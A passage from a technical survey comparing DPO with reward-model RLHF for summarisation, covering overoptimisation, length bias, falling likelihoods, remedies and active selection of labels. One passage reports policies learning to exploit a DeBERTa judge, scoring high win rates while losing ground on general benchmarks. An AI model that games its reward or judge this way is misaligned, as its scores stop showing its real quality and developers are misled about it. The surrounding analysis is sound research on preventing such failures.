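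This explanation fits summarisation well, because two good summaries of a post often make the same points in different words. It also suggests that offline DPO loses the most quality when the labelled summaries differ in style from those the model writes, as they usually do when a developer reuses old pairs. The Hamiltonian experiment is strong evidence against the claim that learning to judge through a policy requires learning to write. It doesn't rule out that a simple standard of quality takes fewer labels to learn, and both effects could contribute to the gap on TL;DR. In either case, a separate reward model makes better use of the labels when ranking new summaries.

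### Evidence from other tasks

Outside summarisation, the advantage of a reward model ranges from negligible to very large. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained 13-billion-parameter models with both methods on each of five labelled datasets. Across 11 benchmarks, PPO scored only 0.7 points higher on average. It gained 2.9 points in coding and 1.3 in reasoning but lost 2.5 in truthfulness, which would matter more than those gains in a summariser. The choice of dataset mattered far more than the choice of method, with DPO's average ranging from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets.

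They also replaced the 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one. The larger model was much better at choosing the best of 16 answers, but PPO's average score rose only from 62.2 to 62.8, mostly because of better results in mathematics. Like Swamy and colleagues' results, this suggests that a reward model doesn't have to be very large.

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, found a clearer lead for PPO. On general dialogue, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, and the rest were ties. When DPO trained on its own answers, labelled by a reward model, PPO's lead narrowed to 36% against 28%. On a safety test, offline DPO gave safe answers 55% of the time. Training it repeatedly on new answers labelled by a reward model raised this to 99.9%, about the same as PPO, but PPO's answers were more helpful.

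In the same study, DPO sometimes did badly even with new samples. On competitive programming problems, where automatic tests supplied nearly perfect labels, the SFT model solved 15.2% of the problems in one test set and PPO raised this to 22.4%, but DPO with new samples solved only 3.2% and offline DPO solved none. PPO also needed careful tuning. On the easiest problems in another programming benchmark, an early version of PPO reduced the success rate from 38.6% to 18.0%, and changes including larger batches raised it to 44.4%.

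DPO's failure on code does not extend to every task with automatic checks. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on chat and, separately, on mathematics. They varied how often they sent the latest weights to the copy of the model that wrote the training answers. A public reward model labelled the chat answers, and a program checked the mathematics.

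| Method | Update of the writing model | Chat win rate (AlpacaEval 2) | Mathematics accuracy (Math500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 27.3% | 47.4% |
| Offline DPO | Never | 53.2% | 53.7% |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 10 steps | 81.6% | 57.2% |
| Online DPO | Every step | 83.1% | 58.7% |
| GRPO | Every step | 75.2% | 58.1% |

Offline DPO in this table already used a reward model to label answers from the starting model, which makes it similar to what Swamy and colleagues call online DPO. The table therefore shows the benefit of refreshing the answers during training, not of having a reward model. An update every ten steps worked almost as well as one at every step, and it allows many answers to be generated in parallel. The chat results may slightly overstate the online methods' advantage, because the reward model's bias towards long answers made theirs longer during training. AlpacaEval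 2 corrects for length, though perhaps not completely.

### What a reward model costs and saves

A developer who has already paid for labelled pairs can train a reward model on them without buying more. The table compares the extra work this takes on TL;DR.

| | Offline DPO | Online DPO, sampled once | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | The pairs | The same pairs | The same pairs |
| Extra models to train | None | Reward model | Reward model and value model |
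| Summaries to generate | None | About 2.3 million | About 1 million in OpenAI's larger run |
| Models in memory during policy training | Two, or one with stored log-probabilities | The same as offline DPO | Three or four |

The 2.3 million summaries comprise 25 for each of about 92,900 pairs. OpenAI generated fewer during PPO, but here the model can generate them all in one batch before training, which is much simpler than alternating between generation and training. Each of Swamy and colleagues' training runs took at most eight hours, although they don't state how many GPUs each run used. Ivison and colleagues say PPO needs significantly more compute than DPO, but they did not measure the difference.

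These costs are small next to those of expert labels. If the reward model, the sampling and the second round of DPO together occupied eight GPUs for a full day at $3 per GPU-hour, they would cost $576. That would buy 17 to 27 physicians' judgements at the earlier estimate of $21 to $33 each. Engineering time would add to the cost, but much less than for PPO, because the optimiser is still DPO.

The number of labels saved is harder to estimate. If doubling the number of labels raised offline DPO's win rate by four points, closing an 11-point gap would take nearly three doublings, so online DPO would need about a seventh as many labels for the same result. If each doubling raised the win rate by eight points, online DPO would need about two fifths as many. Both rates of improvement are hypothetical. Shi and colleagues prove that RLHF can need fewer labels than DPO in one idealised setting,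 which gives some support for a saving.

With very few labels, the reward model becomes the main risk. Swamy and colleagues reduced only the preference data and still trained their SFT model on about 117,000 example summaries, whereas a hospital may have few preference labels and few example summaries. Tang and colleagues also found that their preference model became less accurate on the policy's new outputs during online training. A developer with a small budget should therefore hold back some human-labelled pairs to test the reward model, have people compare the summaries before and after each online round, and stop training when they no longer prefer the new ones. An AI judge could replace the reward model, but the policy would then learn the judge's preferences instead of those in the labels.

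## How DPO training degrades summaries

DPO can make a model's summaries worse than they were before training, and the decline sometimes begins during the first pass through the labelled pairs. The summaries may grow too long or become unlike any that the labellers compared. The usual training statistics aren't a reliable warning, so somebody has to judge the summaries directly.

### Overoptimisation without a reward model

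DPO's implicit reward, like a separate reward model, scores every possible summary, including the vast majority that nobody has compared. DPO has no separate reward model whose errors the policy could learn to exploit, but its scores come from the policy's own probabilities, so if a bad summary scores too high, the policy already generates it too often.

The loss does little to correct such errors because it does not constrain the probability of an unlabelled summary, as in the earlier example with summaries A, B and C. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the same thing happens when two labellers disagree about whether A or B is better. If the reference model writes A and B equally often, the loss is lowest whenever the policy also does so, even if it writes C 98% of the time.

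They also trained a small network to make three choices in a row, with three options each time, giving 27 possible sequences. The network learned from three example sequences and then from a single labelled pair. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences outside the data. Results varied a lot between runs, and in some DPO runs the preferred sequence kept much of its probability. One labelled pair is extremely little data, but real datasets cover a far smaller fraction of the possible summaries than this data covers of the 27 sequences.

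A low β probably makes the problem worse. In theory, each word's probability depends on a weighted average of the estimated values of everything that could follow it, with higher values given more weight. Suppose the reference model considers ten next words equally likely, and nine have a value of 0 but training has mistakenly given the tenth a value of 1. The weighted average is 0.25 when β is 0.5, 0.77 when β is 0.1 and 0.98 when β is 0.01, so at the lowest setting one overrated continuation is enough to make the whole path look good.

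### Quality rises and then falls

Rafailov and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test of this on summaries. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 TL;DR pairs, using DPO, IPO and a version of SLiC that includes the reference model. They tried seven values of β for each size and method, giving 63 combinations, and used GPT-4 to compare each model's summaries of 256 posts with summaries from the dataset.

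For all three losses, the win rate first rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the reference model. The 1B models overoptimised almost immediately and did much worse than the larger ones. IPO stayed closer to the reference model than DPO or SLiC at the same β, and at 6.9B it showed little or no overoptimisation. This supports the theoretical case for IPO's finite target, although IPO did badly in the later experiment with flipped labels.

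A formula from earlier work on RLHF fits these results well. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, then

win rate ≈ d (a − b log d),

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). It had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence itself, but a quadratic in d did about as well, so the results establish the hump more firmly than the exact formula. With 256 posts, each win rate has a margin of error of about six points, and the evidence lies in the pattern across many runs.

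Runs with a low β often did best after only 25% of the data, about 23,000 pairs or 180 updates, and then declined. The learning rate took the first 150 updates to reach its full value, so the decline began soon after that. Because the checkpoints were far apart, the true peak may have come somewhat earlier or later.

The other 69,000 labels may still have been useful, since a higher β or a lower learning rate might have let the model learn from them without drifting so far. But in a loosely constrained run, buying more pairs of the same kind and training on all of them can produce a worse summariser.

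### Choosing when to stop

Held-out loss is a poor guide to when to stop DPO training, though developers rely on it in most machine learning. Rafailov and colleagues found no strong relationship between that loss and the win rate. For DPO and SLiC, the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly didn't predict the win rate any better. For IPO, that share was weakly related to the win rate, but only because larger models were better at both ranking and writing. The relationship disappeared among models of the same size. Tang and colleagues had found much the same for offline policies in their simulated experiment.

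To check whether the new model writes well, a developer has to spend part of a small labelling budget on fresh judgements of its summaries. Held-out pairs can be used to measure loss and ranking accuracy, but they contain other models' summaries. Comparing four checkpoints with the SFT model on 100 posts each would take 400 judgements, which would cost $100 to $270 at the crowd prices for Reddit posts and $8,400 to $13,200 at the estimated rates for physicians. The difference between two such win rates has a margin of error of about 14 points, so this test could detect a collapse but not a small decline.

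An automatic judge could narrow down the checkpoints first, and the held-out pairs can be used to test whether that judge agrees with people. Some warning signs need no labels. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, recommend watching the k most probable next tokens at each position. Performance tends to decline when probability concentrates on fewer of these tokens, which means the model is losing variety, or when their combined probability shrinks, which means it is giving more weight to unlikely tokens.

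### How a mild taste for length grows

In the TL;DR data, the summaries that labellers preferred are on average only 8% longer than the ones they rejected (37.9 tokens against 35.2). Yet when Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia-2.8B on these pairs with DPO in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, the model's summaries were about twice as long as those in the data. Lower values of β produced longer summaries.

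Park and colleagues give an example of what the extra words can contain. A 40-year-old woman writes that her husband of 17 years never wants to go on a date night. The DPO summary calls him a boyfriend of two years, claims that the couple used to go out regularly, and then adds a second summary that repeats the first. The researchers picked this post because DPO did badly on it, so it doesn't show how common such faults are.

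To find the cause, they compared the implicit reward with length. On the labelled summaries, the two were barely related. On summaries that the DPO models wrote themselves, length explained between 30% and 46% of the variation in the implicit reward. They conclude that the model extends a weak pattern in the data far beyond the lengths it trained on. Part of that correlation probably follows from how the reward is calculated, however, so the doubling in length is better evidence for their conclusion. The implicit reward is a sum over tokens, and on a policy's own output those terms are positive on average, so longer summaries would tend to score higher even if the policy had no bias toward length.

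Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found that length explained more of the implicit reward in smaller models and in models kept close to the reference model. They suggest that a model with little room to change learns the simplest pattern in the labels first.

### A penalty on length

Park and colleagues' remedy subtracts α|y| from the reward in the RLHF objective, where |y| is the number of tokens in the summary and α sets the size of the penalty. The same derivation that leads to DPO then gives

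L = −log σ( β log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) + α(|y_w| − |y_l|) ).

The new term attributes part of each choice to length, so the policy doesn't have to account for that part. Suppose α is 0.05 and the preferred summary is ten tokens longer than the other. The new term is then 0.5, and the pair's gradient weight at the start of training is 0.38 instead of 0.50. If the preferred summary is ten tokens shorter, the weight is 0.62. Labellers who chose a shorter summary probably had a reason other than length, and their choices now count for more.

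The ratio of α to β determines how strong the penalty is. In the ideal policy, each extra token multiplies a summary's odds by exp(−α/β), which is 0.90 when α is 0.05 and β is 0.5, but 0.61 when β is 0.1. (Anyone reusing the settings should know that the paper's passage on TL;DR win rates gives α as 0.2 and 0.5. Elsewhere it uses 0.02 and 0.05, which are more plausible.)

On TL;DR, the penalty brought summary lengths much closer to the SFT model's. At the same β, the win rate as judged by GPT-4 fell slightly, but the drop wasn't statistically significant. A better comparison is between models with equally long summaries. Penalised models with a low β wrote summaries as long as plain DPO's with β at 0.5, and their win rate was close to 15% higher. The judging prompt didn't mention concision, and GPT-4 tends to favour longer summaries under such a prompt, so the test was, if anything, biased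 against the penalty.

Park and colleagues also thought length might explain why DPO peaks so early. In their dialogue experiment, plain DPO reached its best win rate within the first 10% of an epoch. By then, its answers were already almost twice as long as the SFT model's. With the length penalty, the win rate rose steadily over two epochs and ended higher.

When Rafailov and colleagues added a length penalty to the 2.8B model on TL;DR, the win rate still rose and then fell, and the penalty may even have made overoptimisation worse. The penalised version also did worse than plain DPO while the policy was close to the reference model. The likely reason is that length is only one of the ways a policy can drift from the labelled summaries.

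Results on chat are mixed too. On a benchmark that corrects for length, Qu, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *LSC-DPO* that the penalty raised DPO's win rate only from 19.2% to 19.5% with Llama-3-8B, but from 17.2% to 19.3% with Qwen3-8B. Another approach changes how the loss counts the tokens of long answers. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that answers were 10% to 40% shorter and overall performance was better.

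### When the preferred answers are shorter

DPO can exaggerate a preference for short outputs as well as long ones. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to give detailed answers with fewer false statements. An automatic fact-checker scored ten answers to each question, and the preferred answer in each pair was the one with the larger share of correct facts. Such answers tend to be shorter, because leaving out a doubtful statement improves the score. Training on these pairs with DPO made the model's answers much shorter.

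Chen and colleagues therefore kept only pairs whose lengths were within 10% of each other. Training on 3,700 such pairs slightly increased the number of correct facts in the model's answers and raised the share of facts that were correct from 45% to 68%. But GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's only 38% of the time. The labels measured only accuracy, without discouraging accurate statements that didn't help to answer the question. GRPO had a similar weakness when accuracy was its only reward, with a win rate of 44%. Adding a reward for relevance raised this to 54%.

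Filtering labelled pairs by length discards labels, which costs little if a program supplied them but wastes money if people did. If the two lengths in a TL;DR pair were unrelated, only about one pair in seven would pass Chen and colleagues' filter. A developer paying for labels would do better to match the summaries' lengths before labelling, or to keep every pair and use the length penalty.

### When both summaries become less probable

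The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log ratios, so it can fall while the preferred summary becomes much less probable.

| Change in log-probability, preferred / other | Preferred summary's new probability | Other summary's new probability | Margin (β = 0.1) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 / −4 | 2.7 times the original | 1.8% of the original | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| −4 / −9 | 1.8% of the original | 0.01% of the original | 0.5 | 0.47 |

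The second outcome is common in practice. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that training can reduce the loss just by making the rejected summary less likely, and that this is easier than making the preferred one more likely because the loss uses log-probabilities. Raising a word's probability from 50% to the maximum of 100% adds only 0.69 to its log-probability, while cutting it to 5% subtracts 2.3. Two summaries of the same post also share much of their wording and style, so making one less likely tends to make the other less likely too.

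A decline in the preferred summaries' average log ratio isn't always a bad sign. If the reference model was trained on those summaries, they resemble its own output, so their average log ratio is roughly −KL(reference ‖ policy), which starts at zero and can only fall as the policy changes. In the earlier example with two summaries, the ideal policy made the better summary more than three times as probable, yet the average log ratio over the reference model's output was −0.42. In Rafailov and colleagues' 2024 experiments, win rates improved during the first part of the decline and got worse only after it had gone further. Kim and colleagues add that, in their idealised model, a training step should lower a summary's probability if the policy overestimates how often that summary wins.

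The lost probability does harm if it goes to text that is worse than either summary in the pair, but not if it goes to better summaries that nobody has labelled. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes a "squeezing effect", in which DPO takes probability from almost every response and moves it to the one that was already most likely. A model that often used a stock phrase would then use it more, whatever the labellers thought of it.

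### Remedies and what they achieve

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace part of the decline to the KL penalty. The DPO loss is the same whether the penalty covers every possible summary or only the labelled ones. The penalty over every summary is lowest when the policy matches the reference model, but the penalty over only the labelled ones is lowest when each has 1/e, or about 37%, of its probability under the reference model. The loss therefore allows a policy to make both labelled summaries much less likely.

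SquaredPO, an alternative to DPO, divides β by the ratio of a summary's current probability to its original one. With β at 0.01, a fall of 4 in a preferred summary's log-probability lowers the margin by 2.2, compared with 0.04 under DPO, so the loss penalises the fall far more. The same fall in a rejected summary raises the margin by 2.2, so there is much less reason to push its probability down further.

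They tested this on TL;DR with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using GPT-4 to compare the trained models' summaries of 512 posts with the original model's. The comparison included χPO, which Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024) propose in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* because they consider the KL penalty too weak to prevent overoptimisation. χPO adds a second penalty that grows faster than the KL penalty when the policy makes a summary much more probable than it was before training.

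| Passes over the data | DPO | χPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 51.2% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 48.3% | 51.0% |

Among the preferred summaries that became less probable in DPO's first training pass, 99.6% became even less probable in each of the next three passes. The corresponding figure for SquaredPO was 4.2%.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, instead reduce the weight of pairs whose summaries the policy has become less likely to produce. They multiply each pair's loss by the two summaries' probability ratios, up to a cap. In the table of log-probabilities above, the pair at +1 and −4 would have a weight of 0.05, and the pair at −4 and −9 a weight of about two millionths. Once both summaries have become very unlikely, the pair has almost no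 influence, so training slows without anyone choosing a stopping point.

Their test used Llama-3.2-3B on TL;DR posts, and a reward model rather than people labelled the pairs and judged the results. At a β of 0.01, DPO with a length penalty and DPO with extra supervised training on the preferred summaries both still overoptimised, peaking after 30% to 40% of the data. The weighted version and χPO did not overoptimise, and the weighted version had the highest average win rate. Human labels are noisier than a reward model's, so the weighted version's advantage might be smaller with people.

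Other recent methods are designed to keep the preferred output probable. *ACPO* (2026), which deals with models that take images as well as text, reports that the preferred answer's implicit reward rises and then holds steady, whereas under DPO it declines after about 1,000 steps. *ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a steady rise with a loss that has no reference model. These curves show that the methods control likelihood, but they are weak evidence of better writing because summaries can improve while likelihood falls.

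None of these remedies needs extra labels, but on TL;DR SquaredPO mostly kept the summaries from getting worse. Its win rate against the original model never rose much above 50%. Plain DPO did at least as well after a single pass. The β of 0.01 was also a fiftieth of the value in the original TL;DR experiment. Stopping early may work just as well for a developer who can afford to check the summaries during training. A more robust loss is most useful when expert judgements are too expensive for regular checks.

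## Getting more from a small budget of human labels

A developer who can afford only a few hundred or a few thousand human labels has to decide which training method to use to get the most from each one, and which pairs of summaries to label. Some evidence suggests that a reward model needs fewer labels than DPO. The evidence for methods that choose which pairs to label is weaker, and choosing pairs at random has often worked about as well.

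### Why DPO may need more labels

Shi and colleagues proved that DPO and RLHF are equally good with unlimited labels, and also studied what happens when labels are limited. Like Swamy and colleagues, they start from the fact that DPO has to learn word-by-word probabilities, while a reward model only scores finished summaries. They add that working word by word can turn a simple reward into a complicated one.

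Suppose labellers care only whether a summary of a post about a break-up mentions the break-up. The reward is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. A reward model needs to learn only that one feature, but the ideal DPO policy also depends on how likely the reference model is to mention the break-up after each possible opening. If that chance is p, the value of the opening is β log(1 − p + p exp(1/β)). With β at 0.5, three openings might compare as follows.

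| First word | Chance that the reference model goes on to mention the break-up | Value |
|---|---|---|
| "Girlfriend" | 60% | 0.79 |
| "Need" | 30% | 0.54 |
| "Feeling" | 10% | 0.25 |

None of these words mentions the break-up, but each has a different value, as does almost every other word the model could choose at any position. The reward has changed from sparse (dependent on few features) to dense (dependent on many).

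Suppose a model represents text with d features, of which k affect people's preferences, and learns from n labelled pairs. In an example that Shi and colleagues constructed, the squared error in the learned reward differences shrinks in proportion to d/n for DPO and to (k log d)/n for a reward model. If d is 1,000 and k is 50, then k log d is about 345, so DPO needs roughly three times as many labels for the same error, ignoring constant factors.

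The choice of k is realistic. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which an effective reward model used between 4.2% and 7.5% of its features. With 1,000 features, those shares give ratios of 3.4 and 1.9. The ratio falls slowly as models get larger. A seven-billion-parameter Llama model has 4,096 features, according to the statistical survey by Liu and colleagues. If 5% of them matter, the ratio is 2.4.

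### How much the theory proves

The constructed example has outputs of only two tokens, and the proof does not extend directly to longer ones. The lower bound on DPO's error also holds only when the number of labelled pairs, n, is at least about d², where d is the number of features. With 1,000 features, that is a million pairs, nearly 11 times the public TL;DR training set. The theorem therefore provides little evidence about small budgets, although the intuition behind it applies to them.

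Another problem is that the reward model's fast rate requires a search for the best set of k features, and there are about 10^85 ways to choose 50 features from 1,000. A practical alternative, which penalises large weights, has an error bound proportional to the square root of (k log d)/n. At a million pairs, that bound is about 0.019, compared with 0.001 for DPO, again before constants. Bounds can be loose, so the practical method isn't necessarily worse than DPO, but the theorem doesn't show that it is better. Developers usually train reward models without either the search or the penalty.

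An experiment by Shi and colleagues gives more direct support. They trained GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) on 1,000 to 9,000 labelled pairs of answers from a safety dataset. One set of labels recorded which answer was better, and another recorded which was safer. On both sets, a separate reward model outperformed DPO's implicit reward as the number of pairs fell. The experiment tested how well the models learned the reward, not how well they wrote. It used three random seeds and did not include summaries.

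On TL;DR, the gap of 10 to 12 points between offline and online DPO stayed roughly constant as Swamy and colleagues reduced the number of labels. If DPO's only handicap were needing more labels, one might expect the gap to grow as labels became scarce. The theory doesn't readily explain this result, but the result doesn't refute it, because win rates don't track reward error exactly.

DPO can also outperform RLHF. Shi and colleagues weakened a reward model by training only its last block of layers, and an online version of DPO then beat RLHF. When they gave RLHF a perfect reward model and instead froze the first half of the policy's layers, RLHF won. With both restrictions, RLHF lost because the reward model was weaker than the policy. They also attribute DPO's lead over PPO in 2023 to a weak reward model, but that can't fully explain it, since DPO also beat PPO runs that used the true reward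 in the film-review test.

The advantage of a reward model also depends on the policy writing summaries word by word. If the policy instead assigned probabilities to whole summaries, using the same features as the reward model, both methods would need the same number of labels. In practice, a developer with few labels has good reason to train a reward model on them, provided the reward model is large enough and fully trained.

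### Letting the model choose the pairs

Active learning is a way of training in which the current model helps to decide which examples people should label. Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, applied it to DPO on TL;DR with a Pythia model of 805 million parameters. Each round had five steps:

1. Draw 2,048 unlabelled posts at random and have the current model write two summaries of each.
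2. Rank the pairs by how useful a label is likely to be.
3. Get labels for the top 128.
4. Add them to the labels from earlier rounds, and train the original SFT model on the whole collection with DPO.
5. Start again with the new model, until the budget runs out.

The experiments compared three ranking rules with random choice. The entropy rule picks posts for which the model is unsure what to write, indicated by low average log-probabilities across eight sampled summaries. The gap rule picks pairs of summaries whose implicit rewards r̂ differ most, measured by |r̂(x, y₁) − r̂(x, y₂)| for summaries y₁ and y₂ of post x. The combined rule starts with four times as many posts, keeps the quarter with the highest entropy, and then applies the gap rule.

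Selecting pairs on which the model is already confident can be useful because DPO learns most from a pair that the model confidently ranks the wrong way. If the model puts the margin between two summaries at 2, the pair has a gradient weight of 0.88 when the human label contradicts the model's ranking and 0.12 when it matches. This selection rule therefore works best while the model is still making many confident mistakes. If 80% of its predictions at that margin were right, the average weight would be 0.27, well below the 0.50 of a pair that the model scores as a tie. The average would exceed 0.50 only if more than half of those predictions were wrong.

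### What selection gained on TL;DR

GPT-4 supplied the labels and also compared the final summaries with the human-written ones on 1,024 posts. The win rates below are averages over nine random seeds, with standard errors of 0.6 to 1.7 points.

| Labels | Random | Entropy | Gap | Entropy and gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 51% | 51% | 52% | 53% |
| 256 | 55% | 57% | 56% | 55% |
| 384 | 55% | 56% | 58% | 59% |
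| 512 | 56% | 58% | 60% | 59% |

With 512 labels, the gap rule's win rate was four points higher than that of random choice, with a margin of error of about three points. With 256 labels, it reached 56%, the same as random choice with 512. The gap rule may therefore need only half as many labels, but the win rate for random choice rose by only one point between 256 and 512 labels, so a small error in either figure would change this estimate a great deal.

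The gap rule could not have helped in the first round, because every implicit reward is zero before training and so all the gaps are tied. That round used a quarter of the 512 labels.

The type of label may have mattered more than how the examples were chosen. Muldrew and colleagues' model reached a 56% win rate with 512 labels on randomly chosen examples, while the larger 1.4-billion-parameter DPO model in *REBEL* reached only 43% after training on the public human-labelled pairs. The two experiments started from different SFT models, so the comparison is loose. But it probably helped that Muldrew and colleagues' model learned from its own summaries, and that the judge that labelled them also assessed the model later.

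GPT-4 was also a more consistent labeller than most people. When Muldrew and colleagues asked it twice about 50 pairs, it gave the same answer more than 90% of the time, compared with about 60% for GPT-3.5. Consistency matters because a rule that selects the model's confident mistakes also selects labelling errors. If the model's confident predictions are right 90% of the time and 5% of labels are wrong, about a third of the apparent mistakes are labelling errors. If 25% of labels are wrong, the share is three quarters. Human labels should be more reliable on pairs with a clear winner, so the real share may lie between these, but the rule could well do worse with human labels than with GPT-4's.

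All this requires extra computation. The four rounds generated more than 16,000 summaries to select 512 pairs for labelling. Each round also included 70 training passes over all the labels collected so far. In total, training processed about 90,000 pairs, counting repeats, which is roughly equivalent to one pass over the public TL;DR dataset. For an 805-million-parameter model, this computation costs little compared with expert labels.

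### Choosing pairs that differ from earlier ones

The gap rule can spend a whole round on near-duplicates, because it scores each pair separately. Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, instead choose pairs that would teach the model something new. For each pair they compute

g = ∇r̂(x, y₁) − ∇r̂(x, y₂),

the direction in which a label would push the model's weights. The pair's score is √(gᵀV⁻¹g), where V is a matrix that adds up ggᵀ over the pairs already chosen. The score is low when earlier pairs have pushed in similar directions.

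Suppose there are only two directions, V starts as the identity matrix, and nine earlier pairs all pushed in the first direction with unit length. A tenth such pair would score √(1/10), or about 0.32, while a pair that pushed in the second direction with unit length would score 1. ActiveDPO updates V after every choice, so it also avoids choosing 50 similar pairs within one round.

Real models have billions of weights, too many for a matrix of this kind, so Lin and colleagues take gradients only for a small set of added weights and compress each gradient to 8,192 numbers. They also scale all gradients to the same length, because longer texts tend to have smaller gradients and the rule would otherwise favour short answers. This scaling made little difference on TL;DR, where summaries have similar lengths.

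In each round, the current model wrote three summaries of each of 1,000 posts, which made 3,000 possible pairs, and the rule chose 50 for labelling. Lin and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B on TL;DR and on long answers to questions. Measured after each batch of 50 labels, ActiveDPO's average reward was generally higher than that of random choice and the other rules, although in one test the methods finished about level. Muldrew and colleagues' rule did well with Gemma but worse than random with Llama-2, especially in later rounds. Lin and colleagues suggest that by then a large gap usually meant the model was confidently right.

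A reward model, not a person, labelled all of these pairs. It had already been trained on the full set of human comparisons, and it also scored the final summaries on 100 prompts per task. A developer who had such a model could label every pair for free and wouldn't need to choose among them. The experiment fairly simulates selection with a perfectly consistent annotator whose preferences also determine the final scores, but it doesn't establish how many human labels the method would save.

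Selected labels are also less reusable. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Gemma-2B on each half of a dataset, then trained both copies on each of three sets of preference pairs. One set was the best of the three for one copy and the worst for the other. A hospital that chose its labels to suit its current model might find them less useful when it changes models.

### Near-ties and the choice of labeller

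Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, recommend the opposite of the gap rule. They argue that labels should go first to pairs whose winner is still in doubt. Suppose the estimated score difference lies between 1 and 5 for one pair and between −0.3 and 0.5 for another. The first estimate is much less precise, but the first pair's winner is already clear, so a label on the second pair is worth more. Their methods beat earlier ones on real and synthetic preference data, judged by the reward model's accuracy and its ability to pick the best of several answers.

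The Bradley-Terry model supports part of this. In a reward model that is linear in its features, the information from a label is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that a labeller prefers one of the two summaries. This product is 0.25 when labellers are evenly split, 0.20 when 73% agree and 0.02 when 98% agree. But Liu and colleagues point out that the information also depends on how much the two summaries' features differ, so a label on two almost identical summaries adds very little even though the pair is nearly tied. The best pairs differ clearly in content but leave real doubt about which summary people will prefer, such as when one covers the cause of a problem and the other covers the outcome.

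Near-ties also take many more labels to settle. If 55% of readers prefer one summary, it takes about 380 labels to establish the majority with 95% confidence, compared with about 14 if 73% prefer it. Training pools information across pairs, so there is no need to establish the majority for each one, but a small budget spent entirely on close calls would still produce very noisy labels.

It may also help to choose the labeller along with the pair. Liu and colleagues describe models in which some labellers' choices follow the underlying scores more closely than others'. In the simplest version, a labeller's reliability is a number that multiplies the score difference in the Bradley-Terry formula, and doubling it quadruples the information from a near-tie. An expert who is twice as reliable could therefore be worth up to four times the price on close clinical questions, while a cheaper labeller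 handles obvious pairs. Reliability varies by subject, so a developer would first need some pairs judged by more than one labeller to estimate it.

### When random choice is just as good

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough challenge to active selection. They compared random choice with Muldrew and colleagues' combination of entropy and gap, using online DPO to train four models of up to seven billion parameters to be helpful, harmless or better at following instructions. Active selection gave no consistent gain, whether reward models or judges from the GPT-5 family did the scoring. It did worse than random choice when GPT-5 mini judged Qwen3-1.7B.

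Oh and colleagues suggest that a modern model's own answers are already varied and informative enough that a random sample provides most of what there is to learn. That would help explain why Muldrew and colleagues found a gain with an older and smaller model. None of the tests involved summaries, though, and summaries of one post are probably more alike than answers to an open question.

Selection did sometimes prevent training runs from collapsing. When Oh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B to be harmless, some runs with random pairs collapsed, and the average score on general benchmarks fell by 10 to 12 points, depending on the judge. With selected pairs, the score barely changed. The differences were much smaller for stronger models, and the selected pairs still didn't produce meaningfully higher win rates.

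Oh and colleagues' results also cast some doubt on tests like Lin and colleagues', which relied on a DeBERTa reward model. With a DeBERTa judge, Oh and colleagues' policies often won more than 90% of comparisons while losing over 10 points on general benchmarks. A high score can therefore mean that the policy has learned to exploit the judge.

Selection made each round about 20 times slower. The slowdown matters when an AI judge supplies cheap labels, but much less when each label costs $21 to $33 of a physician's time. A stronger objection to selection with expert labels is that it may not improve the results.

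Better selection rules may still help. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports that two new selection methods produced significantly stronger models than fixed rules of thumb did, across several prompt sources and training algorithms. It also notes that finding the best answer is a different task from finding the most informative pair.

A developer with a small budget can hardly check which account applies, because reliably detecting a four-point difference between two win rates takes roughly 1,200 test posts, more than twice the 512 labels in Muldrew and colleagues' largest TL;DR run. Choosing pairs to label at random is therefore a sensible default, perhaps after removing near-duplicates.

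### Stretching labels with a second model

A developer can use a few human labels to train a model that labels many more pairs. *D2PO* (Singhal, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) keeps updating such a model, called a discriminator, throughout training. The policy generates pairs of answers, the discriminator picks the better answer in each pair, and the policy trains on the labelled pairs with DPO. At intervals, a more trusted source labels a small batch of the newest pairs, and both models train on those labels.

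The updates matter because a reward model gets less reliable as the policy changes. In one experiment, a fixed reward model trained on 50,000 labels was little better than chance on some tasks by the end of policy training. D2PO's discriminator was trained on far fewer labels but stayed better than chance, because some of those labels were for the policy's current outputs.

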